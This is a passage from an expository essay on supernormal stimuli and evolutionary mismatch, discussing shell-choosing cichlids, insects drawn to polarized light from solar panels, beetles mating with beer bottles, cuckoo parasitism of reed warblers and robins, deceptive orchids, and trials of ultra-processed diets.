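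The division between the two kinds of dimension is not perfect either. Livesey and McLaren (2009) taught people to tell apart two very similar colours and then tested them on a wider range of hues of equal brightness. Responses showed a peak shift at first, but by the end of testing they rose steadily across the range of hues. Since brightness did not vary, intensity can't explain the rise. People may have worked out a rule such as "the greener, the better", which has no built-in limit.

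### Fish that choose large shells

Preferences for exaggerated features are best known from mate choice, where they have another explanation. If females prefer long tails, males evolve longer tails, and the daughters of long-tailed males tend to inherit the preference, so preference and tail can drive each other to extremes. *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection* reports a model of this process in which a greater loss of fitness from preferring small ornaments did not explain why large ones are more common. An asymmetry like Staddon's may therefore matter less when the preferred feature can evolve in response.

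*Neolamprologus multifasciatus*, a cichlid a few centimetres long from Lake Tanganyika, shelters and breeds in empty snail shells. The shells can't evolve in response to the fish, which live in them only after the snails have died. Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, scanned a natural shell and 3D-printed versions of it that differed in overall size, length, width of the opening or number of holes. They gave each of 80 fish seven versions to choose from and checked after 20 hours which one it had occupied. Most of the fish were tested four times.

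The shell size the fish preferred averaged 2.6 standard deviations above the natural mean, on a scale that ran from three below to three above. This preference was open-ended, meaning that it was still rising at or near the largest size on offer. The fish also favoured long shells and intact ones, but cared much less about the width of the opening.

This preference could overshoot, but the experiment did not show it doing so. Natural shells averaged 43.2 mm in length with a standard deviation of 5.8 mm, so a shell three standard deviations above average would measure 60.6 mm. The longest of the 113 wild shells the team measured was 60.0 mm. Bose and colleagues call their largest replicas extreme but ecologically plausible, and leave supernormal shells to future work.

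Within this range, the preference may be correct. A fish in a long shell can retreat further from a predator, and the team had seen predators pull fish out of shells. Very large shells are also rare, so a fish that wants a larger shell than it can find usually settles for an ordinary one.

A preference that rises with size need not extend to every other change. Almost all the natural shells coil to the right, and when the researchers offered the fish a choice between a normal replica and its mirror image, 28 of the 34 fish that chose took the normal one. The fish may have been avoiding something unfamiliar, or they may have evolved to use right-coiled shells.

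### What would count against extrapolation

Staddon's asymmetry and the intensity effect both produce a preference that ranks ordinary eggs well and keeps rising for eggs beyond the normal size range. Giant eggs were too rare for selection to correct this extrapolation.

Peak shift fits this description less well. Egg volumes in the Finnish colony had a standard deviation of 7.7 per cent of the mean, so if a normal egg has size 10, roughly one natural egg in five is larger than 10.6. A gull whose response peaked at 10.6 would prefer an egg of that size to the very largest, although chicks from the largest eggs survived best. This mistake would probably do little harm, since the gull would incubate the other eggs as well, but it would occur with ordinary eggs under ancestral conditions.

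Researchers could test the extrapolation account by offering gulls pairs of natural eggs of different sizes. If the birds showed no preference for the larger egg, or preferred the smaller, their response to giant dummies could hardly be a continuation of their response to real eggs. Evidence that birds whose ancestors often lost broods to oversized objects liked such objects as much as other birds do would also count against the account, because selection would have had ample opportunity to weaken the preference in those birds.

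In newly hatched domestic chicks, the preference for larger objects does not keep rising with size. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, describe earlier experiments in which chicks reacted most to balls 10 to 20 cm across, and less to balls of 5 cm or of at least 25 cm. In their own tests, chicks hatched in darkness saw one large square and five small ones with the same total area. When the squares were red, 35 chicks went first to the large one and 11 to the small ones, but when they were yellow, more chicks went first to the small ones.

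A defender of extrapolation could argue that selection did set an upper limit, because ancestral chicks often saw animals larger than their mother and gained nothing by following them. That may well be right, but it is easy to say once the result is known. To make it a prediction, we would first need to find out which sizes the ancestors met, how often they met them, and how much wrong choices harmed them.

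## Can a cue be almost perfectly reliable until the environment changes?

Horizontally polarized light may be such a cue for insects that breed in water. Sunlight vibrates in all directions at right angles to its path. When it strikes a smooth, level surface at a slant, the surface mostly reflects the part that vibrates horizontally. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 300 species of aquatic insects, including mayflies, caddisflies and dragonflies, fly towards this light when they search for water.

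Száz, Mihályi and colleagues (2016) point out in *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels* that water is by far the strongest and most widespread natural source of this light. They report that mayflies and horseflies typically respond to a surface as water if more than 15 per cent of the reflected light is polarized and the direction of polarization is within 10 degrees of horizontal. Few dry things in nature meet both conditions. Most ground is too rough, and glossy leaves can polarize light but tilt in many directions. A desert mirage looks like water to people but would not fool such an insect, because it is skylight bent by hot air, and the bending does not change the polarization.

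Dark artificial surfaces easily produce the polarization cue for water, because they reflect light from the surface and return very little from below. In a pond, some light scatters back from the bottom or from particles in the water and dilutes the polarized reflection. In an invented example, a pond's surface reflects 4 units of fully polarized light and another 4 units of unpolarized light return from below, so half of the total is polarized. If a black panel reflects the same 4 units but returns only 0.4 from below, the polarized share is 91 per cent. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues give similar ranges, with 30 to 70 per cent for natural water and commonly 80 to 99 per cent for man-made objects. Solar panels, windows and asphalt can all polarize light more strongly than water does.

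The ranges probably overlap, however. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* gives a range of 15 to 90 per cent for water. In Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues' own measurements, a dark green metal tray polarized up to 80 per cent of visible light when dry and 79 per cent when it held 8 cm of water. Insects can also mistake a weakly polarizing surface for water. Száz and colleagues worked at a Hungarian road where mayflies and midges swarm every year, although its asphalt polarizes light only weakly. The broken link between the cue and water therefore seems to matter more than the panels' extra polarization.

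Strong polarization may once have been a sign of good water as well. *Reflected polarization guides chironomid females* concludes that female non-biting midges choose where to lay their eggs by the percentage of reflected light that is polarized, which can indicate how much food the water holds for larvae. If so, selection would have favoured a preference for natural ponds with stronger polarization, and the attraction to panels would extend that preference, much as a gull's preference for giant eggs may extend a useful preference for larger real eggs.

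### Solar panels and white lines

In Horváth's 2010 study of solar panels, solar cells with black frames drew 6.9 times as many mayfly landings as cells with white frames, according to Enviweb's summary, *Reducing the potential 'ecological trap' of solar panels*. The team also compared unbroken black surfaces with surfaces divided by white lines. The table shows how many insects came to the unbroken surface for each one that came to the divided surface.

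| Insects | Shiny black test surfaces | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Mayflies | 16.7 | 6.6 |
| Caddisflies | 26.5 | not given |
| Long-legged flies | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| Horseflies (touchdowns) | not given | 8.7 |

The 10- to 26-fold reduction that Lloyd and colleagues report for panels thus comes from the black test surfaces. The reduction on actual panels was roughly 3- to 9-fold, which is still a large effect for white lines that lower the panel's performance by only about 1.8 per cent.

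The size of the effect is evidence about the cue. If insects responded to the total amount of polarized light, covering about 2 per cent of a panel with white lines should have reduced landings by about 2 per cent. Unpolarized light from the lines could also dilute the light from the black cells, especially for an insect too far away to make out the lines. But even if white reflected ten times as much light as the cells, the lines would supply only about 15 per cent of the reflected light. A panel that had polarized 90 per cent of its reflected light would still polarize about 76 per cent, which is more than most ponds do.

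A better explanation is Lloyd and colleagues' inference that the insects' vision evolved to find fairly large bodies of water and does not respond to reflective patches enclosed by small non-reflective boundaries. The cue would then be an unbroken expanse of horizontally polarized light, which should identify water more reliably than polarization alone. The landing counts do not rule out the possibility that the white lines repel insects for some other reason.

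Reducing polarization without breaking up the surface has had mixed results. Száz and colleagues compared shiny black glass with matte, anti-reflective black glass. On a sunny horse farm, the matte glass attracted fewer horseflies. On a shaded road at dusk, it attracted no fewer midges, and mayflies preferred it even though it polarized light slightly less, which suggests that stronger polarization does not always attract them more.

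Lamps, as well as polarized light, can bring insects to an artificial surface. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) describes how a bridge's lamps and polarized reflections both affected mayfly swarms at the Danube. Dividing a surface with white lines would not stop the lamps from attracting insects.

### Beetles on beer bottles

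A mating cue can fail in a similar way. The Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* is glossy, golden-brown and about 4 cm long. Males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* recounts that in September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found males in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded squat brown beer bottles known as stubbies.

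They then placed four stubbies on open ground. Two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it, according to WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013). One male stayed on a bottle while ants bit its genitals. Beer did not attract the males, since the bottles were long dry and the males did not gather at the open end.

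Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to light reflected from the small bumps on it. That is plausible for a beetle whose females are brown and shiny, but the test used only stubbies, so it could not separate the effect of colour from that of the bumps. Separating them would require brown bottles without bumps and bumpy bottles of other colours. The test also did not offer a live female beside a bottle, so it shows that males mistake bottles for females, but not that they prefer bottles, as a supernormal stimulus would require.

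In the beetles' native scrub, a large, shiny, brown object with a bumpy surface was presumably almost always a beetle. A male that mounted any such object would have made few mistakes until people threw away bottles there. It is unclear how much harm the mistake now does. A male that will not leave a bottle may lose all his chances to mate, but the females he misses may mate with other males, so the mistake could harm the population much less than it harms him.

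### Ecological traps

An evolutionary trap occurs when a rapid change in the environment leads animals to prefer a harmful option to a safer one, for example when choosing a mate or food. An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap in which animals prefer a worse habitat to a better one.

To show that a habitat is an ecological trap, researchers must establish that animals prefer it, that they leave fewer descendants there, and that they could have settled somewhere better. Neither crowding nor poor breeding is enough evidence, because stronger animals may have driven weaker ones out of the best places, or the animals may have settled there only after better places filled up.

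Comparing preference with breeding success can take years. In *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands*, Courtois, Garant and colleagues (2021) followed a population of tree swallows in Quebec for ten years, using 400 nest boxes in landscapes with different intensities of farming. They first identified the features that made the birds choose a box, then checked how those features related to reproduction.

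Insects that lay eggs on artificial surfaces are an easier case because aquatic larvae cannot develop on dry glass, so researchers can tell the eggs are lost without following them for a season. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection and subsequent growth* calls these insects perhaps the most compelling examples of ecological traps. But Horváth's study measured attraction but not its effect on reproduction in the wild. If one female in a thousand lays on a panel, the panel is a trap for her but may hardly affect the population.

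A trap's effect on a population depends on more than the death rate in the trap. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015) used a computer model of habitats linked by migration in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*. They found that traps did the most damage when they were highly attractive, greatly reduced fitness and made up a large share of the available habitat. A very attractive panel may therefore do little harm in a landscape full of ponds.

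We can be much more certain that such traps exist than of how common they are. Robertson and Hutto reviewed the evidence in 2006 and found few solid examples. Adding up later reports would not give a reliable rate, because researchers tend to look for traps where they already suspect them. The evidence for some recent cases is also incomplete. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* (2025) describes young reef fish settling on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species are there. It treats this as a potential trap. To show that it is an actual trap, researchers would need evidence that the young fish do worse on dead coral than on live coral within reach.

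The 2026 fieldwork by Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues suggests that even polarized light does not trap as many species as one might expect. They put four metal trays beside natural water at each of 20 sites in western Mexico. Two trays were dark green and polarized about 80 per cent of visible light, and two were shiny steel and polarized about 20 per cent. One tray of each kind held water and the other was dry.

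Dragonflies and damselflies of 17 species used the trays, but at every site other species ignored them. Two of the four most common visitors showed no preference among the trays. A third, a damselfly, tended to choose the green ones, perhaps because it normally perches on plants. The researchers had expected less attraction to polarizing surfaces in places with more cars, where selection might already have weakened the response, but found no clear difference.

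Polarization may still matter to dragonflies despite these results. The trays stood half a metre from natural water, so the insects had a better option close by. Of the 136 individuals recorded, 130 were males, so the test also provides little evidence about where females lay. The one female seen laying eggs did so in the trays that held water. Dragonflies may check temperature, humidity or smell before they breed, in which case polarized light would attract them to a surface but not determine whether they breed there.

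Seven female water beetles died on the dry steel tray, probably from heat. That tray polarized light only weakly, so a surface can kill insects without being a supernormal stimulus.

### How reliable was polarized light before people?

Horizontally polarized light may have been an almost perfectly reliable cue for water, because level water polarizes light this way and few natural surfaces do. But we can't infer from this how often insects in ancestral conditions chose the wrong surface.

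Polarized light may have led some aquatic insects to their deaths millions of years before people made solar panels. Amber, which is fossil tree resin, contains adult aquatic insects, although the trees grew on land. After field studies beside a creek in a Hungarian forest, Horváth, Egri and colleagues (2019) suggested in *How did amber get its aquatic insects* that polarized light from resin attracted insects looking for water.

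Florida Museum's *Amber a death trap for watery creatures* describes an experiment by David Dilcher in which resin flowed into water and trapped insects there, so the insects in amber need not have mistaken anything for a pond. Both processes may have happened. Either way, we can't calculate the error rate from a collection of trapped insects, because it leaves out all the insects that found water.

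The harm that a mayfly suffers from laying eggs in the wrong place is indirect evidence of how rare this mistake once was. Adult mayflies live for only hours or days, so a female that lays on a dry surface may lose all her offspring. If so, the average loss in ancestral conditions, *α* × *c*, would equal *α*, the share of females that made the mistake. If that share had been one in a thousand, a mutation that prevented the mistake without harmful side effects would have had an advantage of 0.001. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, this is twenty times the rough threshold below which chance outweighs selection. Mayflies still lay on asphalt, so the mistake was probably rarer than that in ancestral conditions, if a mutation could have prevented it with few harmful side effects.

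Polarized light may never have been an almost perfectly reliable cue for mayflies. A mayfly that tested every surface before laying eggs might run out of time or be eaten, so selection could have left a noticeable error rate. Even when polarized light correctly indicates water, it doesn't show whether the water contains fish or will last until the larvae mature. To estimate the older error rate, researchers could search for eggs on resin, wet rock and other natural surfaces in places without roads or glass, and compare their number with the eggs in nearby water. But this would measure the mistakes of present-day insects in a landscape that resembles the ancestral one, and their ancestors' error rate may have been different.

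## Did selected cues also mislead animals in the conditions they evolved in?

Small birds such as reed warblers regularly raise a cuckoo in place of their own young, and no human invention causes this. Davies (1999) describes how in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*. A female common cuckoo takes one egg out of the nest, lays one of her own and leaves, all within ten seconds. Her chick hatches first. A few hours later, still naked and blind, it pushes the hosts' eggs out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about five weeks, while it grows to six times their own weight.

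Cuckoos have been part of their hosts' environment for much longer than solar panels have been part of mayflies'. Many suitable hosts remove strange eggs, but birds that cuckoos can't use, because they nest in holes or feed their young on seeds, rarely do. Davies concludes that the hosts evolved this defence in response to cuckoos, which must have taken many generations. So even in the conditions reed warblers evolved in, a nest could contain a cuckoo, and feeding it did not serve the warbler's own reproduction.

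### One chick that sounds like a brood

A lone cuckoo chick receives about as much food as an average brood of reed warblers. Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble published an explanation in 1998. They first replaced broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo. The warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo, so size alone does not explain how much a cuckoo is fed.

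The difference came from the chicks' calls. A reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, and a hungry brood about 3.6 times. A single cuckoo chick calls 5.6 times a second, while a blackbird or thrush chick calls about once. When the researchers played cuckoo calls through a loudspeaker beside a blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed it as much as they fed a cuckoo chick. Recordings of a reed warbler brood had the same effect.

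A cuckoo chick's calling is exaggerated, but its reed warbler hosts work about as hard as they would for their own brood. They judge how much food to bring from both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear. The cuckoo shows them one mouth instead of several, and its rapid calls make up for the missing ones, much as an excess in one feature of a dummy egg could make up for a fault in another. The warblers can work harder for a while if researchers add chicks to the nest, but Davies suggests that a cuckoo may gain nothing by demanding a rate of feeding that its hosts cannot keep up.

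Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo solves the same problem visually. Its chick has a bare yellow patch on each wing, very similar in colour to the inside of its mouth, and it raises and shakes a wing almost every time a host brings food. Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda saw hosts try to put food on the patch instead of in the mouth (*Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition*, 2005). When researchers painted the patches black, the chicks got less food, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*. The patches don't look much like open mouths to people, but the nests are fairly dark.

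The common cuckoo's red mouth does not seem to work this way, although biologists often supposed that its colour, brighter than in the hosts' chicks, was a supernormal stimulus. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, tested this by reddening the mouths of the hosts' own chicks. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave these chicks no more food than their nestmates, and changing the mouth colour of whole reed warbler broods had no effect either. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, object that experiments of this kind ignored how birds see colour, so a mouth that looks cuckoo-red to people may not look so to a warbler. Even so, the results count against a general preference for redder mouths.

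Cuckoo begging calls do not work on every species. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played these calls beside barn swallow nests in north-eastern China, where cuckoos seldom use swallows as hosts. The parents did not feed their chicks more often when they heard the calls. Males visited less often during recordings of cuckoo chicks from reed warbler nests and of a cuckoo chick from a swallow nest. Females visited less often only during the recordings from reed warbler nests.

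The decrease is less certain than the lack of an increase. The hour without a recording always came first, so the swallows may have fed less later for other reasons. Comparing cuckoo calls with swallow calls avoids this problem, but the team played the swallow calls louder, at about 66 decibels, compared with 62 and 59 for the cuckoo calls. The cuckoo recording from a swallow nest also came from a single chick. Since females did not feed significantly more when they heard extra swallow chicks, playback may be a poor way to increase feeding in this species.

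Familiarity with a parasite cannot fully explain these differences. The shiny cowbird also lays in other species' nests, but great tits are not among its hosts. Even so, Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which great tits fed their young more often when they heard cowbird chicks. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* describes similar variety among hosts, some of which favour the calls of their own species, while others respond to any begging call or prefer features that their own young lack.

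### False females and ponds with fish

Several hundred species of orchid attract pollinators by imitating female insects. This strategy has evolved independently on at least four continents, according to *Sexual deception* (Lehtonen, 2014). *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* explains that the flower typically gives off a nearly perfect copy of the female's sex pheromone, a scent that attracts males, and that one of its petals somewhat resembles her in look and texture. A male that tries to mate with the flower picks up pollen and may carry it to another flower.

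Biologists had assumed that sexually deceptive orchids did male insects almost no harm. *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation* (Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein, 2008) reported that insects visiting Australian tongue orchids often ejaculate on the flowers. A male wasp can waste thousands of sperm this way, according to *Orchid sexual deceit has male wasps in a loved-up frenzy* (2008). Males may also leave a real female early to visit a flower, or fail to find a female among the false scents.

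In these wasps, fertilized eggs develop into daughters and unfertilized eggs into sons, so a female can have sons without mating. A male that never mates has no offspring. The orchids may benefit from preventing matings, because more unmated females means more males to pollinate orchids in the next generation.

A male that wastes sperm on an orchid does not necessarily father fewer offspring, however, and one that learns quickly may lose little. *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?* notes that only a fraction of the males attracted to such orchids go far enough to pollinate them. Most soon avoid the place where they met the flower, so researchers have to keep moving their flowers to attract more. Tongue orchids have the highest pollination rate known in a sexually deceptive orchid, Choi reports in *Bug Has Sex with Orchids*. To measure what males lose, researchers would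 need to compare how many daughters males father in places with and without the orchids.

Some aquatic insects sometimes lay their eggs in ponds with fish, which is a harmful mistake even though nothing is imitating a safe pond. Lloyd and colleagues, who take this example from the ecologist Mark McPeek's work, consider the insects that end up among fish to be as mismatched as island birds that encounter rats for the first time.

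They also raise the possibility that spreading eggs across ponds limits risk. If ponds without fish sometimes dry out, a lineage that used only those ponds could lose all its young in a dry year, and eggs laid among fish might serve as insurance. In that case, some of these apparent mistakes would be part of a successful strategy. The insects would then be poor evidence against exactness, unless researchers could show that insects that more consistently choose fishless ponds leave more descendants over many years, both wet and dry.

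### When it pays to accept a fake

An animal with a stricter rule rejects more fakes but also more real eggs or mates. Davies and two colleagues calculated this trade-off for reed warblers in 1996, using cuckoo eggs that closely resemble the warblers' own.

A reed warbler lays four eggs on average. If it accepts every egg in its nest, it keeps all four when there is no cuckoo egg and loses them all when there is one. If it tries to remove a cuckoo egg, it picks the wrong egg in 30 per cent of cases and loses all its own eggs. In the other 70 per cent, it removes the cuckoo egg but cracks an average of half an egg of its own. The cuckoo has already taken one of the four, so 2.5 remain. A warbler that tries to remove a cuckoo egg therefore keeps an average of 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75 eggs.

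A suspicious warbler also loses eggs when no cuckoo has visited its nest. Davies and his colleagues assumed that it makes mistakes in 30 per cent of these cases too, throwing out an average of 1.2 of its own four eggs each time. It then keeps, on average, 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.64 eggs.

| Warbler's rule | Eggs kept without a cuckoo egg | Eggs kept with a cuckoo egg | Average if 6% of nests have a cuckoo egg | Average if 22% do |
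|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 4 | 0 | 3.76 | 3.12 |
| Try to remove the foreign egg | 3.64 | 1.75 | 3.53 | 3.22 |

Accepting is better when 4(1 − *p*) is greater than 3.64(1 − *p*) + 1.75*p*, where *p* is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg. This holds when *p* is below about 17 per cent. (Davies gives 19 per cent because he rounds 3.64 to 3.6.) Cuckoos lay in about 6 per cent of reed warbler nests across Britain, so a typical British warbler does better to accept. The share at Davies's fenland sites was 22 per cent in 1985, so rejecting would have been better there.

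Reed warblers behave roughly as the calculation predicts. They rejected 3 per cent of model eggs that resembled their own, but 56 per cent when researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. At Wicken Fen, cuckoos laid in 22 per cent of nests in 1985 and in 2 to 6 per cent by the mid-1990s. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected poorly matching eggs fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change, so individual warblers probably adjust to the risk. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* supports this with two populations that were about equally good at recognizing foreign eggs but differed in how often they rejected them.

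Accepting every egg can be the best rule available to a warbler even though it loses offspring by it. At the British average, *α* is 0.06 and *c* is a whole brood, so warblers that accept every egg lose 6 per cent of their reproduction to cuckoos. A warbler that recognized cuckoo eggs without error would keep an average of 3.91 eggs instead of 3.76, even allowing for cracked ones. This 4 per cent advantage is about 800 times the rough threshold below which chance outweighs selection in a population of 10,000. Treating whatever is in the nest as their own was therefore not effectively exact for reed warblers.

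Selection is easily strong enough to act on this mistake, but as warblers get better at recognizing cuckoo eggs, it also favours cuckoos whose eggs are harder to recognize. The more closely cuckoo eggs resemble the warblers' own, the more common cuckoos must be before rejecting eggs benefits the warblers. If warblers made mistakes in 5 per cent of cases instead of 30, rejecting would benefit them whenever cuckoos used more than about 2.5 per cent of nests.

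Male wasps may do best to accept fake females even when they meet more fakes than real ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a male meets nine orchid flowers for every female, and that trying to mate with a flower loses him a hundredth of what he gains from mating with a female. If he tries to mate with everything, he gains 1 − 0.09, or 0.91 of a mating, for every ten encounters. A choosier male that avoids nine-tenths of the flowers but also passes up a fifth of the females gains 0.8 − 0.009, or about 0.79. The choosier male would do better only if each flower lost him more than about a fortieth of a mating. So the number of offspring males lose to orchids matters more than how often they are fooled.

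### How hosts changed when foreign eggs became common

The reed warbler calculation does not explain why dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs. A dunnock's eggs are plain turquoise and the cuckoo's are pale brown with dense spots, so a dunnock that looked for the difference should rarely make a mistake. Cuckoos in Britain use dunnocks about as often as hosts that reject eggs, but dunnocks rejected none.

Selection may not have had enough time. The brown-headed cowbird, which also lays in other birds' nests, has spread through North America in the last two hundred years as people cleared forests. Davies cites an analysis by Hosoi and Rothstein which found that grassland and scrub birds, its old hosts, reject its eggs more than forest birds that have met it only recently. Cowbird eggs are new to these forest birds, as solar panels are to mayflies, so accepting the eggs is not evidence that cues misled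 the birds in the conditions they evolved in.

Alternatively, accepting may be a stable outcome, even for eggs that look quite different from the host's own. A bird with a small bill may be unable to remove a thick-shelled egg, and abandoning the nest may reduce its breeding success more than raising the parasite alongside its own young. Some parasites may also punish rejection. Experiments with magpies in Spain suggest that great spotted cuckoos destroy the broods of hosts that remove their eggs. And as rejection spreads among hosts, parasites may become so rare that the remaining hosts do better to accept. Davies expects each explanation to be right for some species.

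American robins show that selection can reduce a frequent mistake. Robins that live alongside cowbirds reject nearly all real cowbird eggs, which are smaller than their own and are beige and spotted instead of plain blue-green. In *Which egg features predict egg rejection responses in American robins?* (2018), Luro, Igic and colleagues put painted plaster eggs into robins' nests in 125 trials and combined the results with 93 trials that Stephen Rothstein published in 1982. They counted an egg as rejected if it disappeared within five days.

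| How the plaster egg differed from a robin's egg | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| No difference in size, colour or spotting | 0% |
| Smaller | 16% |
| Beige | 37% |
| Spotted | 68% |
| Smaller, beige and spotted | 100% |

Rothstein had found that robins rejected none of the large, unspotted eggs with a cowbird-like background, but he tested only eight of them and used a whiter paint. Otherwise the two studies agreed well. Natural robin eggs vary in size and colour, so a robin that tolerates a small difference in one of these features is less likely to throw out its own egg.

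Selection seems to have given robins more cues to check, but no direct way to tell which eggs are their own. None of the robins removed a blue plaster egg of the right size. Rothstein thought that robins compare each egg with a mental image of their own eggs. Luro and colleagues suspect that robins are tuned specifically to reject cowbird eggs, because robins in a later experiment responded to differences along the natural range of egg colours but ignored differences along an artificial range, though they could presumably see them. Under both explanations, robins judge an egg by its appearance, which is still a proxy for kinship.

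Learning can also mislead hosts. Many learn what their own eggs look like, but a young bird whose first clutch contains a foreign egg may learn to recognize that egg as its own and accept similar ones from then on.

Reed warblers that remove a badly matching egg will still feed any chick in their nest. In 1993, Arnon Lotem proposed that this is because learning to recognize their chicks from the first brood would be too risky. If a cuckoo hatched in that brood, it would throw out everything else, so the parents would learn to recognize only the cuckoo and would reject their own young in every later brood. They could then lose every brood they ever had, whereas accepting any chick loses them only an occasional one.

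Lotem's argument implies that hosts can more safely learn to recognise their young where parasite and host chicks grow up together, because the parents then see their own chicks too. Parasitic *Vidua* finches in Africa grow up alongside host chicks, and their mouths closely match the patterns and colours of the host chicks' mouths. This match would be expected if hosts refused to feed chicks that looked wrong, but Davies notes that experiments still had to test whether hosts learn to do so.

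## Is ultra-processed food a case of a drive failing outside its ancestral range?

Cuckoos and orchids exploit other species, but people make exaggerated stimuli for themselves. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, uses this idea to extend Tinbergen's work to human appetites. She argues that instincts for food, sex and territory evolved to draw attention to things that were necessary but rare. Manufacturers now supply stronger versions in any quantity, including very sugary drinks and French fries, which Barrett considers a driving force behind obesity.

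Barrett dates these instincts to life on the savannah 10,000 years ago. But Lieberman, Worthington and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing measured dietary variation within and between tropical hunter-gatherer groups* that people lived everywhere from the tropics to the Arctic before farming. A taste for sweet things is probably older than our species, since apes also take honey when they can. Whether a sugary drink is a supernormal stimulus, like the giant egg, depends on what our ancestors ate.

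Most of the experimental evidence concerns ultra-processed foods. These are industrial products, such as sweets and mass-produced bread, made mostly from cheap extracted ingredients and additives. They supply more than half of the calories people eat in Britain and the United States.

In the mismatch scheme, E2 is a world full of ultra-processed food. T could be either a liking for sweet and fatty tastes, as Barrett suggests, or the signals that make people stop eating. If T is the liking, people should find processed food especially attractive. If T is the stop signals, people may eat more of it without liking it any better.

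### What sweetness and fat indicated to foragers

Sweetness usually indicates sugar, and fat is the most concentrated source of energy in food, with 9 kcal per gram compared with 4 for protein or carbohydrate. A forager who liked both would have sought out foods that supplied the most energy.

The Hadza of northern Tanzania, a few hundred of whom still live mainly by hunting and gathering, rank honey as their favourite food. Men climb tall baobab trees and face stinging bees to get it. Pontzer, Wood and Raichlen (2018), in *Hunter-gatherers as models in public health*, estimate that honey provides about 15 per cent of the calories the Hadza bring back to camp, ranging from 1 to 50 per cent by month. Men also eat a lot of honey while foraging, which raises the estimate for honey and bee larvae together to 16 to 20 per cent. According to Knowable Magazine's *Our ancestors ate a Paleo diet.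 It had carbs*, honey provides most of the calories in February, berries in July and meat in September.

The Hadza can eat very large portions of honey. Scientific American's *Honey Makes Up Nearly 20 Percent of Diet in Tanzanian Group* mentions half a litre of raw honey, eaten straight. That is about 2,100 kcal, slightly more than a Hadza woman uses in a day.

Lieberman and colleagues compiled 15 studies of 11 groups of tropical hunter-gatherers. The table gives a selection, with two figures where two studies covered the same group.

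| Group | Calories from honey (%) | Calories from sugar, including honey (%) | Calories from fat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | 5 and 18 | 25 and 36 | 13 and 15 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 3 and 22 | 17 and 29 | 21 and 20 |
| Jarawa, Andaman Islands | 17 | 22 | 34 |
| Efe, Central Africa | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| San, southern Africa | 0 and 0 | 4 and 14 | 65 and 54 |

It is hard to argue that modern food has pushed sweetness beyond its ancestral range. Honey is about four-fifths sugar, while a typical cola is about one-tenth. Some foragers get a larger share of their calories from sugar than many people in rich countries do.

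Recent foragers are an imperfect guide to the past, however. All the groups studied traded with outsiders, and missionaries provided some of the Aché's food during the research. Farmers had already taken much of the best land. Many studies lasted only a few weeks and missed food that people ate away from camp, so the two Aché figures for honey may differ because of the method or the season. Smithsonian Magazine's *Humans, the Honey Hunters* reports that honey can supply 80 per cent of the Efe's calories, whereas the table's figure of 15 per cent comes from 33 days of observation.

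Honey leaves no scraps that fossilize, so nobody can measure how much of it people ate 50,000 years ago. The best indirect evidence may be the honeyguide, a bird that leads Hadza men to large hives and eats the comb and larvae they leave exposed. Pontzer points out in the interview with Knowable Magazine that the birds have adapted to people getting a lot of honey, and that this adaptation would have taken a long time.

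### Trials of ultra-processed food

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, ran the first randomized trial of an ultra-processed diet. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital in the United States for 28 days. They ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed diet for the other two, in random order. Both menus offered twice the energy each person needed, and the meals contained similar amounts of sugar, fat, fibre and salt. Participants could eat as much as they liked.

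Participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. Their intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, but in the final week it was still 459 kcal a day higher than on the unprocessed diet.

The effect seems to depend on the menu or the setting. Participants spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use, and the researchers served a different menu on those days. On chamber days, participants ate almost the same amount on both diets, 2,651 kcal of ultra-processed food and 2,627 kcal of unprocessed.

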